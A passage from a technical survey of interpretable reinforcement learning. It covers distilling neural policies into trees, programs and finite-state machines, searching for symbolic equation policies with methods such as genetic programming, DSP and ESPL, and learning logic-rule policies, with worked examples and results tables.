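But neither version of the search solved the task, which requires an average return of 195. They reached 143 and 183, while the teacher reached 197.5. VIPER's tree with one test had a perfect return on a similar task, so the failure was probably due to the search rather than the short format.

### Keeping the teacher close to the program

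A good teacher may behave in ways that no short policy can reproduce. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that distilled trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the teacher well. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss of return the distillation gap. Their method, PROPEL, reduces it by changing the teacher along with the program:

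1. Start with a program, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Add a small neural correction, so that the action is program(s) + λ × network(s), where λ is a small number.
3. Train the network by reinforcement learning while the program stays fixed.
4. Use the combination as the teacher, and fit a new program to it with repeated queries.
5. Discard the network and return to step 2 with the new program.

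If the program sets the accelerator to 0.40 and the correction adds 0.05, the next program has to learn to output 0.45. The teacher therefore stays close to something a program can express. Verma and colleagues prove that fitting errors don't accumulate over the rounds. Their proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so that the search can't get stuck at an inferior solution, but convexity isn't guaranteed in a racing simulator.

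The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means that more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Neural network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 109.8 (16%) |
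| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

The NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, and so did VIPER's trees. PROPEL avoided most of these crashes, but it started from a hand-written controller that never crashed and was very slow, at 244 to 403 seconds per lap. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a neural network instead, its agents also failed on several tracks. The results therefore show that PROPEL can greatly improve a safe program, but not that it can produce a good program from a poor network.

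### Extracting an automaton from a network with memory

A recurrent network stores information from earlier steps in a vector of numbers, so anyone trying to understand its choices must also understand this memory. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such a network into a Moore machine, an automaton in which every state has a fixed action.

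Koul and colleagues first run the trained network and collect its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each image. They train two smaller networks to compress these into codes made of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals. They then insert both into the original network, so that all information passes through the codes. If the score drops, they retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Each distinct code that then occurs becomes a state or an observation symbol in a finite-state machine. A standard algorithm merges logically equivalent states.

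In Pong, this reduced the machine from about 380 states to three or four, and it still got the maximum score of 21. Its next state depended only on the current observation, so the policy didn't use memory. In Bowling, the machine had only one observation symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves. Koul and colleagues note that this isn't obvious from watching it play.

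The machines did less well on Breakout, scoring between 377 and 423 while the network scored 773. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machines never did. This moment is so rare that it hardly affects the average reconstruction error, but the missed press lost the machines nearly half their score. VIPER's weights address the same problem for decision trees.

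A small machine can also be misleading. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging combines situations that look completely different to a person, so they kept the large machine and shortened only the stretches in which it makes no decision. For Pong, this left a single three-way decision, which depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

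Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one by one and restored them only if the score fell. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch without lowering the score, because the games were deterministic and a fixed sequence of moves was enough. A saliency map for Pong would have highlighted the ball and suggested that the agent needed to follow it. The original network does react to the ball, so the pruned machine shows which decisions the policy needs, not which ones it makes.

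Results were mixed in tasks with random starts. The cart-pole machine kept a perfect score of 500 with four states and two decisions, both based mainly on the pole's speed and angle. The LunarLander machine still had over 1,300 states and at least 184 decisions, far too many for a person to follow.

### How far copying extends

Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a good copy had to be. Some fairly simple copies solved Pong, which has 20 variables, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but no copy solved Seaquest, which has 180. However, the study's trees had at most 128 nodes and learned from at most 100,000 samples, and INSIGHT's equations scored above the 2,000 points that the study required in Seaquest. The copies' failure there may therefore be due as much to their size and training as to the game.

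The form that best balanced simplicity and return depended on the environment. It was a small neural network for LunarLander and a tree for Pong. Simpler copies did not always perform worse. In Pong, they were the only ones that solved the game, perhaps because they could not reproduce accidental details of the teacher's behaviour.

Recent methods try to keep copies manageable in different ways. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets each test in a tree combine several variables and turns the tree into a program that people can edit, and its programs matched their teachers. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes a tree step by step and measures the return after each cut, so a user can see how much return a shorter policy loses.

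*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers radio networks, where a controller sets many values at once. It fits a separate symbolic policy to each value, because searching for them all together would involve too many combinations. These policies can conflict, so another module enforces the constraints between them.

### Explaining the teacher or replacing it

A symbolic policy needs high fidelity to the trained network if it is meant to explain the network, and a high return if it is meant to replace it. *ReShap* (2026) and others measure fidelity by counting every disagreement equally, regardless of how much it lowers the return.

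Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case. In a small version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with squares numbered from −9 to 9. A trapdoor in square −8 leads to a reward of 30, the right end gives 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. The teacher walks left to the trapdoor and goes down. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten squares it visits but walks past the trapdoor and earns 0, while a copy that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten squares and earns 29.5.

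VIPER's weights would not help here. Going down where there is no trapdoor ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action lowers the return by 30 in almost every square, and the square with the trapdoor gets no extra weight. Calculating exactly how much each copy's own actions lower the return does identify the better copy.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found both mismatches in Atari games:

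| Copy | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, always left | 90% | 0, teacher 30 |
| Corridor, always right | 10% | 29.5, teacher 30 |
| MsPacman, logistic regression | 82.9% | noticeably below the teacher |
| RoadRunner, decision tree | 54.7% | slightly above the teacher |

The RoadRunner tree could replace its network but would explain it poorly, since the two choose different actions in 45 percent of states. The MsPacman copy predicts most of its network's actions but should not replace the network for playing the game.

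The two aims also need different test states. An explanation has to match the teacher in the states the teacher visits, while a replacement has to act well in the states it reaches itself. Repeatedly querying the teacher shifts the training data towards the states the copy reaches, which suits a replacement. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger even though its tree only explains the agent. This can teach the tree how the agent would react in unusual situations, but a small tree may then describe the usual ones less accurately.

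Some studies measure both how closely the symbolic policy matches the original network and how well it performs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copies a balancing controller with continuous motor commands into a tree that chooses from a fixed set of commands. The two would rarely match exactly, so the paper measures fidelity by the squared error and correlation between their commands. It measures performance by the tree's return and how often the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps.

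A symbolic policy with a high fidelity score can still make serious mistakes. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) approximates the networks that control simulated creatures with short formulas. One formula chose the same action as its network on all but three of 512 random inputs. In two of those three, it chose left where the network chose right. Random inputs don't reflect how often a creature meets each situation or how much harm a wrong move would do there, so the test doesn't show whether these mistakes are harmless or fatal.

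## Searching for a policy in the form of an equation

A formula that reproduces most of a network's actions can still fail at the task. Researchers can avoid this by running each candidate formula in the environment and judging it by its return. The search is difficult because changing one symbol can make a good formula useless, and there are too many formulas to try them all.

### Genetic programming

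Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas and breeds new ones from the best. It stores each formula as an expression tree, with an operator at every fork and a variable or number at every tip. Take the cart-pole policy 10θ + ω, where θ is the pole's angle and ω is its angular speed:

```
      +
     / \
    ×   ω
   / \
 10   θ
```

Crossover swaps branches between two trees. Suppose the parents are 10θ + ω and 3x − v, where x and v are the position and speed of the cart. Swapping the branches 10θ and v produces v + ω and 3x − 10θ. Mutation alters a single tree, for instance by changing the 10 to 10.8.

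Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Policy Approximation*, used this kind of search to improve a policy they already had. They first calculated the expected future reward of a one-joint robot arm on a grid of states. Policies taken directly from such a grid tend to switch abruptly between motor commands and stop slightly short of the target. An equation fitted to the policy controlled the arm at least as well, with much smoother commands. But the grid calculation becomes impractical for systems with more than four state variables, and the method still needs an existing policy to fit the equation to.

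Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, searched by return instead. They had industrial plants such as gas turbines in mind, where trying out bad policies costs too much. They therefore trained neural networks to predict the next state from recorded data, and tested the formulas in this learned model. For cart-pole, the data consisted of 10,000 steps with random pushes. Each new generation of 1,000 formulas had five sources:

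- Crossover supplied 45 percent. Each parent was the best of three formulas drawn at random.
- Another 5 percent were unchanged winners of such draws.
- Simplified formulas made up 10 percent. For example, the program replaced 2 + 3 with 5.
- A further 10 percent were copies of the best formulas with slightly different numbers, which had to beat the original to survive.
- The remaining 30 percent were new random formulas, which kept the population varied.

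The search ran for 1,000 generations and tested formulas from 1,000 starting states, so one run took roughly a billion simulated episodes.

Longer formulas can perform better but are harder to read, so the search returns the best formula at every level of complexity and the user chooses among them. Hein and colleagues count one point for each variable, number, addition, subtraction or multiplication, two for a division and five for an "if", so 10θ + ω has a complexity of five points. In cart-pole, formulas with fewer than five points did much worse than a neural policy, while those with 13 or more had a median penalty of at most 27.5, compared with 27.1 for the neural policy. A weighted sum of all four state variables has 13 points if one of the weights is 1. The ten runs also produced formulas with the same variables and similar ratios between their weights, so the result was probably not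 an accident of one search.

These penalties come from the learned model. On the true cart-pole dynamics, the median formula with 11 or more points did better than the network. Hein and colleagues suspect that the network had exploited errors in the learned model, which is harder for a short formula to do. Formulas with 11 or more points also beat the network on a simulated industrial plant with 180 inputs and three actions. Formulas fitted to the network's actions failed badly there.

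### Training a network to write formulas

Crossover and mutation make random changes. Deep symbolic policy (DSP), the method in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, trains a recurrent neural network to write promising formulas:

1. The network writes a batch of formulas, one symbol, or token, at a time. For each position it gives every token a probability and then draws one.
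2. Each formula controls the agent for several episodes, and its average return becomes its score.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the best formulas in the batch become more likely.
4. After many batches, a separate optimiser tunes the numbers in the best formulas.

The network writes each operator before its inputs, so the tokens +, ×, 5, θ, ω stand for 5θ + ω. A counter records how many places in the tree are still empty. It goes from 1 to 2 after the plus sign and to 3 after the multiplication sign. Each of the next three tokens fills one place, and the formula is complete when the counter reaches 0. Before writing each token, the network receives the operator above the next empty place and the token beside it, if there is one.

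Step 3 uses a risk-seeking policy gradient. An ordinary policy gradient raises the average score of the batch, but only the best formula matters in the end. DSP therefore ignores every formula below a high threshold, such as the score that only the top 10 percent reach. If that score is 400, a formula that scores 460 gets a weight of 60 and one that scores 405 gets a weight of 5. Formulas that score 390 or 20 have no effect, so the network isn't penalized for risky attempts that fail.

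This makes it easy for the network to settle too early on one way of starting a formula. To counter this, DSP adds a bonus for keeping the token probabilities spread out and adjusts their initial values.

When the numbers are tuned last, a good structure may score badly with the wrong numbers and drop out before the optimiser reaches it. *DisCo-DSO* (2024), from the same line of research, searches for the structure and the numbers together.

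### Anchoring

A robot with several motors needs a formula for each. The two-legged BipedalWalker has 24 state variables and four motors. With eight operators and three constants, there are 35 possible tokens. If each formula can have up to 30 tokens, the four formulas together contain up to 120, which gives at most

35¹²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸⁵

combinations. DSP avoids this joint search by first training a neural policy, called the anchor, that can already walk. It then searches for a formula for the first motor while the anchor controls the other three. The best formula takes over that motor permanently, and the search moves on to the next. After four rounds, none of the network is left. Searching for the formulas one at a time gives at most

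4 × 35³⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

candidates. Both figures are upper bounds, since many token sequences are not valid formulas and others are equivalent, such as θ + ω and ω + θ.

Anchoring also makes the scores more informative. A good formula for one hip gets a low return if the other three joints move at random, but it can get a high return if the trained network controls them. The formula can move its joint differently from the network as long as the robot still walks, whereas a teacher would provide actions to imitate.

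However, the saving depends on being able to find good formulas one at a time. The first has to work with the anchor's gait, and later ones have to work with the first. If a simpler gait requires all four joints to change at once, the search is unlikely to find it.

### Pruning a network of operators

*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESPL, a method that works without the anchor. ESPL starts with a network that contains a vast number of formulas and prunes it until one short formula remains. The network's units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients, and the weighted connections between them supply the additions and constants. Every layer also receives the original state variables and the results of all earlier layers, so a simple term can skip operators it doesn't need.

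Each connection has a probability p of staying in the formula. At every training step, ESPL draws a one or a zero for each connection and multiplies its weight by that number. It then adjusts the weights and probabilities to reduce

L = L_SAC + α₁ × L_penalty + α₂ × max(Σp − l, 0)

The first term comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and favours actions with a high estimated return. The second penalises inputs that an operator can't handle, such as a negative number for a logarithm. In the third, Σp is the expected number of remaining connections and l is the number allowed, which shrinks during training. At the end of training, between 0.3 and 1.6 percent of the connections remained, and almost every probability was close to 0 or 1.

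A choice between zero and one has no useful gradient, so ESPL uses zeros and ones to compute the action and a smooth approximation of the choice to compute the gradient.

Earlier methods kept formulas short by penalising large weights. In the formula 17.17θ + 1.2ω, this penalises the first term 14 times as much as the second, although each makes the formula one term longer. When Guo and colleagues used this penalty instead of the masks, the return fell from 309 to 7 on BipedalWalker and from 2,442 to 1,546 on Hopper.

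ESPL trains its policy without a teacher. During training, it uses one neural network to estimate the value of each action and another to set how much the agent explores, but neither is part of the finished policy.

ESPL needs far fewer episodes than DSP because it learns from every step, while DSP gets one score for each formula. On the five tasks with a single action, ESPL used 500 episodes and DSP used two million. Guo and colleagues report that ESPL needs thousands of times fewer episodes, but this is true only of those five tasks. On LunarLander, Hopper and BipedalWalker, ESPL used 1,000 to 3,000 episodes and DSP used 400,000, or about 130 to 400 times as many. The DSP figures don't include training the anchor or tuning the numbers.

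In the racing simulator TORCS, ESPL's equations completed a lap of the Aalborg track in 107.9 seconds, about two seconds faster than PROPEL's trees. ESPL did not need a hand-written controller to start from.

### Which equations a person could use

ESPL found these policies. Here s1, s2 and so on are the state variables of each task in their usual order, and a1 to a4 are the actions. A final tanh function maps every action into the range from −1 to 1.

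```
CartPole
a1 = 17.17 s3 + 1.2 s4

MountainCar
a1 = 8.06 sin(9.73 s2 - 0.18) + 1.26

Pendulum
a1 = -(4.27 s1 + 0.62) (1.9 s2 + 0.42 s3)

Double pendulum on a cart
a1 = 12.39 s5 + 0.34 - 4.48 sin(0.35 s2 + 4.51 s5
     + 1.23 s6 + 7.97 s8 + 1.23 s9 + 0.08)

Pendulum swing-up on a cart
a1 = 4.33 sin(0.17 s1 + 0.14 s2 + 0.49 s3 + 1.76 s4
     + 0.33 s4 - 0.29) - 0.65

LunarLander
a1 = (0.14 - 2.57 s4) (0.48 - 0.68 log(0.5 s2)) - 1.44
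a2 = -5.72 s3 + 4.42 sin(2.54 s5 + 0.03) - 0.4
     - (-6.5 s6 - 2.13 cos(0.78 sin(4.15 s1 - 0.05) + 1.98)
        - 0.98) / (4.71 s7 + 0.77)

Hopper
a1 = -0.32 s12 - 1.46 s8 - 0.83 s10 - 0.92
     - 0.11 sin(0.26 s11 - 5 s13 - 2.57 s6 + 0.38)
a2 = -0.52 s12 - 3.63 s4 - 4.58 s8 + 0.58
     + 0.68 exp(-7.31 s11 - 2.5 s13)
     + (-1.62 s6 + 3.89 s9 - 4.7) / (1.33 - 0.44 s13)
a3 = 0.83 + (1.12 s1 - 0.47 - 0.1 E1 (5.59 s1 - 0.08))
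            / (0.23 + 0.21 E2)
     E1 = exp((10.05 s1 - 1.76 s6 + 1.65) Q)
     E2 = exp((10.05 s1 - 1.76 s6 + 1.48) Q)
     Q  = 0.22 s13 - 1.88 s14 + 1.32

BipedalWalker
a1 = 1.45 - 2.94 cos(-0.73 s5 + 1.32
     + (0.06 - 1.06 s3) (-1.33 s12 - 0.28 s6 + 0.41))
a2 = 7.53 exp(0.4 s1 - 0.13 s6 - 0.52 sin(1.5 s7 - 0.24)) - 11.1
a3 = 0.55 - (1.07 s6 + 0.41) / (4.56 s9 - 0.54
     + (0.2 - 3.01 s21) (-1.8 s1 - 0.03 s7 - 0.96))
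a4 = -0.28 + (-3.32 s12 + 5.64 s3 + 0.29 s22 - 2.46)
             / (3.26 s23 - 1.45)
```

The cart-pole equation is easy to use: it pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning or falling. The mountain car equation is simpler than it looks. The car's speed, s2, always lies between −0.07 and 0.07, where the sine is almost a straight line that crosses zero near a speed of 0. The policy therefore amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving. Hein and colleagues found the same rule as a formula with a single symbol, push = speed.

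In the pendulum equation, s1 and s2 are the cosine and sine of the angle from upright, and s3 is the angular speed. Near the top, the first bracket is positive, so the minus sign makes the motor push against any lean or movement. Near the bottom, the cosine is close to −1 and the bracket is negative, so the part of the push that depends on speed acts in the direction of movement and swings the pendulum higher. This short formula thus contains both a swing-up rule and a balancing rule, and switches between them at about 98 degrees from upright.

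In LunarLander, the main engine fires only if a1 is positive. The height is s2 and the vertical speed is s4. For a spacecraft falling at a speed of 0.3, the equation gives −0.57 at a height of 1 and 0.85 at a height of 0.1, so the engine stays off high up and fires near the ground. A person could check this rule with a calculator, but they would also need to know about safeguards that the printed equations don't show. For example, the logarithm is undefined at a height of 0, so ESPL uses the logarithm of 0.001 instead.

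The equations for the two robots are much less useful to a reader. The third Hopper equation appears to switch gradually between two simple rules for the foot joint, where s1 is the body's height relative to its starting height. When the exponentials are near zero, the action is about 4.9 × s1 − 1.2. When they reach the maximum that ESPL allows, it is about 0.8 − 2.5 × s1. In the last BipedalWalker equation, s23 comes from a sensor that measures the distance to the ground ahead. If the sensor detects nothing within its range, s23 is 1 and the equation becomes a weighted sum in which forward speed and the second knee's angle drive that knee in opposite directions.

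A reader can calculate an action by hand and sometimes explain what an equation does. But the formulas are little help in predicting whether the robot will stay upright, because that depends on how all four equations interact with the physics over hundreds of steps.

Guo and colleagues had ten researchers rate how clear each equation seemed on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers did not have to predict what the agent would do. The equations for cart-pole and mountain car scored 5, while those for the main robots scored much lower, with 3.1 for BipedalWalker and 2.6 for Hopper. DSP's equations, which are shorter on average, received similar ratings.

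### Comparing the returns

The two papers rank the same DSP policies very differently. In their own comparison with seven neural methods, Landajuela and colleagues give DSP the best average rank over the eight tasks, 2.63. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, its average rank is 4.625. The table shows their results for both symbolic methods and for TD3, the neural method with the best average rank:

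| Task | DSP | ESPL | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 99.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Pendulum | −155.4 | −151.7 | −155.1 |
| Double pendulum | 9,149.9 | 9,359.9 | 9,359.3 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 891.9 | 890.4 | 892.3 |
| LunarLander | 261.4 | 283.6 | 272.1 |
| Hopper | 2,122.4 | 2,442.5 | 2,743.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 311.8 | 309.4 | 314.2 |
| Average rank among ten methods | 4.625 | 3.5 | 2.875 |

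Guo and colleagues copied DSP's returns from the original paper, so its two-place drop in average rank does not come from worse policies. Adding ESPL to the comparison accounts for half a place. The other one and a half places must come mainly from higher scores for the neural methods, for which Guo and colleagues kept the best of three runs. DSP's returns also came from its best run, chosen from three per action, or 12 for BipedalWalker.

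Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On the double pendulum, DSP comes ninth out of ten with a return only 2 percent below the best. Its policy there is a single variable, possibly multiplied by a number, while ESPL's has six terms inside and outside a sine. Many engineers would accept that loss to get such a short formula.

The clearest gap is on Hopper, where DSP earned 77 percent of TD3's return and ESPL earned 89 percent. On BipedalWalker, which has more motors, both came within 2 percent of TD3. Equations can therefore match neural policies on most of these tasks, but the claim that equations do better depends on which neural scores are used for comparison.

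### Work in 2025 and 2026

In *Addressing Dimensional Scaling in Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Locomotion Policies*, Fransen, Bowden and Hadfield (2025) built versions of BipedalWalker with up to 128 legs, each with two joints, to test what happens when a robot has many more motors. Their method, Fast Symbolic Policy (FSP), trains a network like DSP's to write the formulas for all joints at the same time, without an anchor. In a second version, all legs share one pair of formulas. Each leg applies them to its own joint readings, with its own offset in the walking rhythm.

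The table shows the distance that the robots covered in 1,000 steps:

| Legs | Neural network | DSP | FSP | FSP, shared formulas | Neural network, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 19.9 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 12.6 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| 128 | 2.0 | not trained | 0.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

With two legs, FSP walked almost as far as DSP, so an anchor is not essential for that robot. With eight legs or more, searching for all the formulas together failed. This is unsurprising, because with only 35 tokens to choose from, a robot with 16 legs has up to 35⁹⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸², combinations of formulas, compared with about 10⁹³ for a shared pair. DSP kept walking further than FSP, but its training time grew 81-fold between 2 and 16 legs, and Fransen and colleagues could not train it on larger robots within 24 hours.

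Sharing also improved the neural network's result with 128 legs, from 2.0 to 13.8. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the assumption that all legs behave alike. Sharing would do little for a robot whose joints all have different functions.

Researchers have continued to use genetic programming alongside these methods. *Kozax* (2025), a genetic programming library, evolves formulas directly by their score and consistently solved the two-link arm task Acrobot. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) adds memory as extra variables with their own equations. These policies did slightly better than formulas without memory on Acrobot and a simple oscillator with noisy sensors. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on eight simulated robot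 tasks. Genetic programming did at least as well as neural methods on tasks with up to three actions and fell behind on those with more. However, DSP did well on BipedalWalker, which has four actions.

Another approach is to let a language model propose the structure. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), the model writes a short control program and a separate optimiser sets its numbers. This gave better policies in fewer rounds than having the model choose the numbers too. DSP tunes its constants separately for much the same reason. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model also writes controllers with adjustable numbers, in the form of programs rather than single equations. They outperformed controllers from two earlier program-writing methods on nine of ten simulated robot tasks.

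### The cart-pole stability analysis

A short equation allows a kind of analysis that is very difficult for a network. DSP's cart-pole policy is roughly

push = 10θ + ω

where a push of 1 means full force to the right. In the version of cart-pole used here, full force is 30 newtons, the cart has a mass of 1 kg, and the pole has a mass of 0.1 kg and a length of 1 m. When the pole is nearly upright, its angular acceleration is approximately

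15.8θ − 43.9 × push

Without a push, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(3.97t), which means it doubles about every 0.17 seconds. With DSP's formula in place of the push, the acceleration becomes −423θ − 43.9ω. A lean of the form e^(λt) then has to satisfy

λ² + 43.9λ + 423 = 0

which gives λ = −14.3 or λ = −29.6. Both are negative, so a small lean dies out within half a second. These values of λ are called eigenvalues. The whole system has four, because it has four state variables, and the policy changes them from (−3.97, 3.97, 0, 0) to (−29.61, −14.3, 0, 0).

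Landajuela and colleagues conclude from this that the system is stable. They rely on the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which is used to infer how a non-linear system behaves near a resting point from its linear approximation. But the theorem applies only if no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, and here two eigenvalues are zero. Guo and colleagues make the same mistake with their own formula, whose eigenvalues are −26.34 ± 6.65i, 0 and 0.

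The two zeros belong to the cart's position and speed, which the formula leaves out. If the pole is upright and still, the push is 0 wherever the cart is and however fast it is moving. On a frictionless track, a cart moving at 0.05 units per second then keeps moving at that speed. If the cart and pole instead start at rest, with the pole leaning 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the policy straightens the pole but sets the cart drifting at about 0.05 units per second.

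The return doesn't reveal this because an episode of 1,000 steps lasts only 20 seconds. A cart at that speed travels one unit in that time, and would need 48 seconds to travel the 2.4 units from the centre to the end of the track. A reader can spot the problem because x is missing from the formula, as it was from the earlier θ + 0.5ω.

The same analysis shows that cart-pole is an easy test for a search. In the linear approximation, any formula c₁θ + c₂ω with c₁ above 0.36 and c₂ above 0 steadies the pole. This is why 10θ + ω and 17.17θ + 1.2ω can both reach the maximum return.

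It also allows an engineer to repair the formula. One possibility is

push = 10θ + ω + 0.1x + 0.3v

This changes the eigenvalues to about −17.4 ± 10.3i and −0.15 ± 0.29i. All their real parts are negative, so the theorem applies, and both the pole and the cart settle at the centre after a small disturbance. The new terms work like the shifted target in the earlier cart-pole program, tipping the pole towards the centre so that the cart follows. The reward used by Hein and colleagues penalises a cart more than 0.5 units from the centre, so a search using that reward would tend to favour equations with such terms.

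## Learning a policy as rules, trees or programs

If the 10 in an equation such as 10θ + ω becomes 10.1, the push changes slightly in almost every state, and a gradient can measure whether the change helps. The rule "if θ > 0.02, push right" provides no such gradient, because moving the threshold to 0.021 reverses the action in the few states between the two values and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Some choices have no intermediate values, since a tree tests either the angle or the speed, and a program either has a second "if" or doesn't.

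Methods that learn rules, trees or programs from reward differ mainly in how they handle yes-or-no choices, which gradient descent can't optimize directly. Many replace each choice with a gradual one and make it yes-or-no again later. SYMPOL keeps the yes-or-no choices and approximates only the gradient. LEAPS and ProRL compare whole programs by their return. Some recent systems have a language model write the rules.

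### Rules with truth values between 0 and 1

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a policy made of weighted logical rules that a policy gradient can train, and tested it on block-moving and cliff-walking tasks. The method builds its candidate rules from templates. Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations.

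Their method, NUDGE, uses a trained network to shorten the list. It starts with simple rules such as "jump if there is an enemy", adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose action probabilities best match the network's. The agent then learns the weights of these rules from reward. In the game GetOut, where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, three of the learned rules were:

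```
0.57  jump:   an enemy is close
0.29  right:  a key is to the right, and the player has no key
0.32  right:  a door is to the right, and the player has the key
```

A simplified calculation shows how a rule becomes an action probability. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that an object is an enemy, and "close" has a truth value of 0.8. The conditions of the first rule then have a combined value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and multiplying this by the rule's weight of 0.57 gives 0.41 for "jump". If "a key is to the right" has a value of 0.9 and the player has no key, the second rule, with a weight of 0.29, gives 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.26 for "right", and the third rule gives 0.

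NUDGE combines rules for the same action with a smooth version of the maximum:

value = γ ln(e^(v₁/γ) + e^(v₂/γ) + …)

With γ = 0.1, the values 0.26 and 0 combine to 0.27. Each action's probability is e^value divided by the sum of e^value over all actions. If no rule supports the other two actions, "left" and "idle", the result is:

| Action | Value | e^value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.41 | 1.51 | 31% |
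| Right | 0.27 | 1.31 | 27% |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 21% |
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 21% |

Every step is smooth, so the gradient reaches the weights. If jumping turns out better than expected, training raises the 0.57. But the formula produces fairly even probabilities. A single rule with a weight of 1 and perfectly true conditions still gives its action a probability of only 48 percent. An agent that has to act decisively must therefore take the most probable action or sharpen the probabilities.

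NUDGE did better than a neural policy in one of three small logic games, was more stable in another and learned faster in the third. In Atari Freeway, where an expert supplied the rules, it scored 21.4, compared with 25.8 for a network. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the network's guidance in the logic games, the agents did worse, even though they had far more rules in two of the three.

*Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) attaches weights to individual predicates instead of whole rules, so it doesn't need a list of candidate rules and scales better.

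### From soft rules to plain ones

Weights such as 0.57 make a rule harder to read, because its effect depends on the weights of all the others. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a network that they can convert into rules without weights. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, adds an offset, and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. With two inputs and weights of 6, the offset determines whether the unit works as "and" or "or":

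| Inputs | "And" (offset −6) | "Or" (offset +6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 6, true | 18, true |
| One true | −6, false | 6, true |
| Both false | −18, false | −6, false |

A weight of −6 means "not". A layer of "and" units feeds a layer with one "or" unit for each action, so each action has a list of alternative rules. The offsets start at a tenth of their full strength, because otherwise the network may not learn any rules. After training, the method removes connections that make little difference and rounds the remaining weights to 6 or −6.

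In a corridor where one square reverses the effect of each move, the method produced the policy "go left in square 1, otherwise go right". If the agent sees only the walls, it can't recognise the reversing square, so the best policy without memory is partly random. The method then keeps the probabilities in the rules. Under one such policy, the agent goes left 58 percent of the time and right 42 percent when there is no wall on either side.

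Rounding can change what a policy does. In one failed run, an "or" unit had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation only the second input was true, and its weight was so small that the output was −0.86, which counts as false. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so one true input was enough to make the output true. Another action was already true, and the agent now had two actions at once.

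This happened in only one of the 26 runs that learned the task, which was to open and pass through three doors. Another six runs never learned it. In blackjack, conversion lowered the win rate from 42.2 to 40.8 percent. In a taxi game, Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that let their model learn from reward, so they trained it to copy a network instead.

The converted rules are easy to edit. When the researchers changed the final step of the door task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it, a network trained on the original task failed. They then added a rule and a condition by hand and converted the edited rules back into a network, which solved the new task in the fewest possible steps without further training.

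### Sharing control with a network

Logic is a poor fit for dodging and aiming, which depend on small movements. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore train a logic policy and a neural policy together and mix their probabilities:

π = β × π_neural + (1 − β) × π_logic

Another set of weighted rules determines β. In Kangaroo, these rules give control to the network when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby. If β is 0.8, the network assigns "punch" a probability of 80 percent, and the logic policy assigns it 0, then the final probability of punching is 64 percent. A term in the training objective makes β less likely to settle at 0 or 1, so that both policies stay in use.

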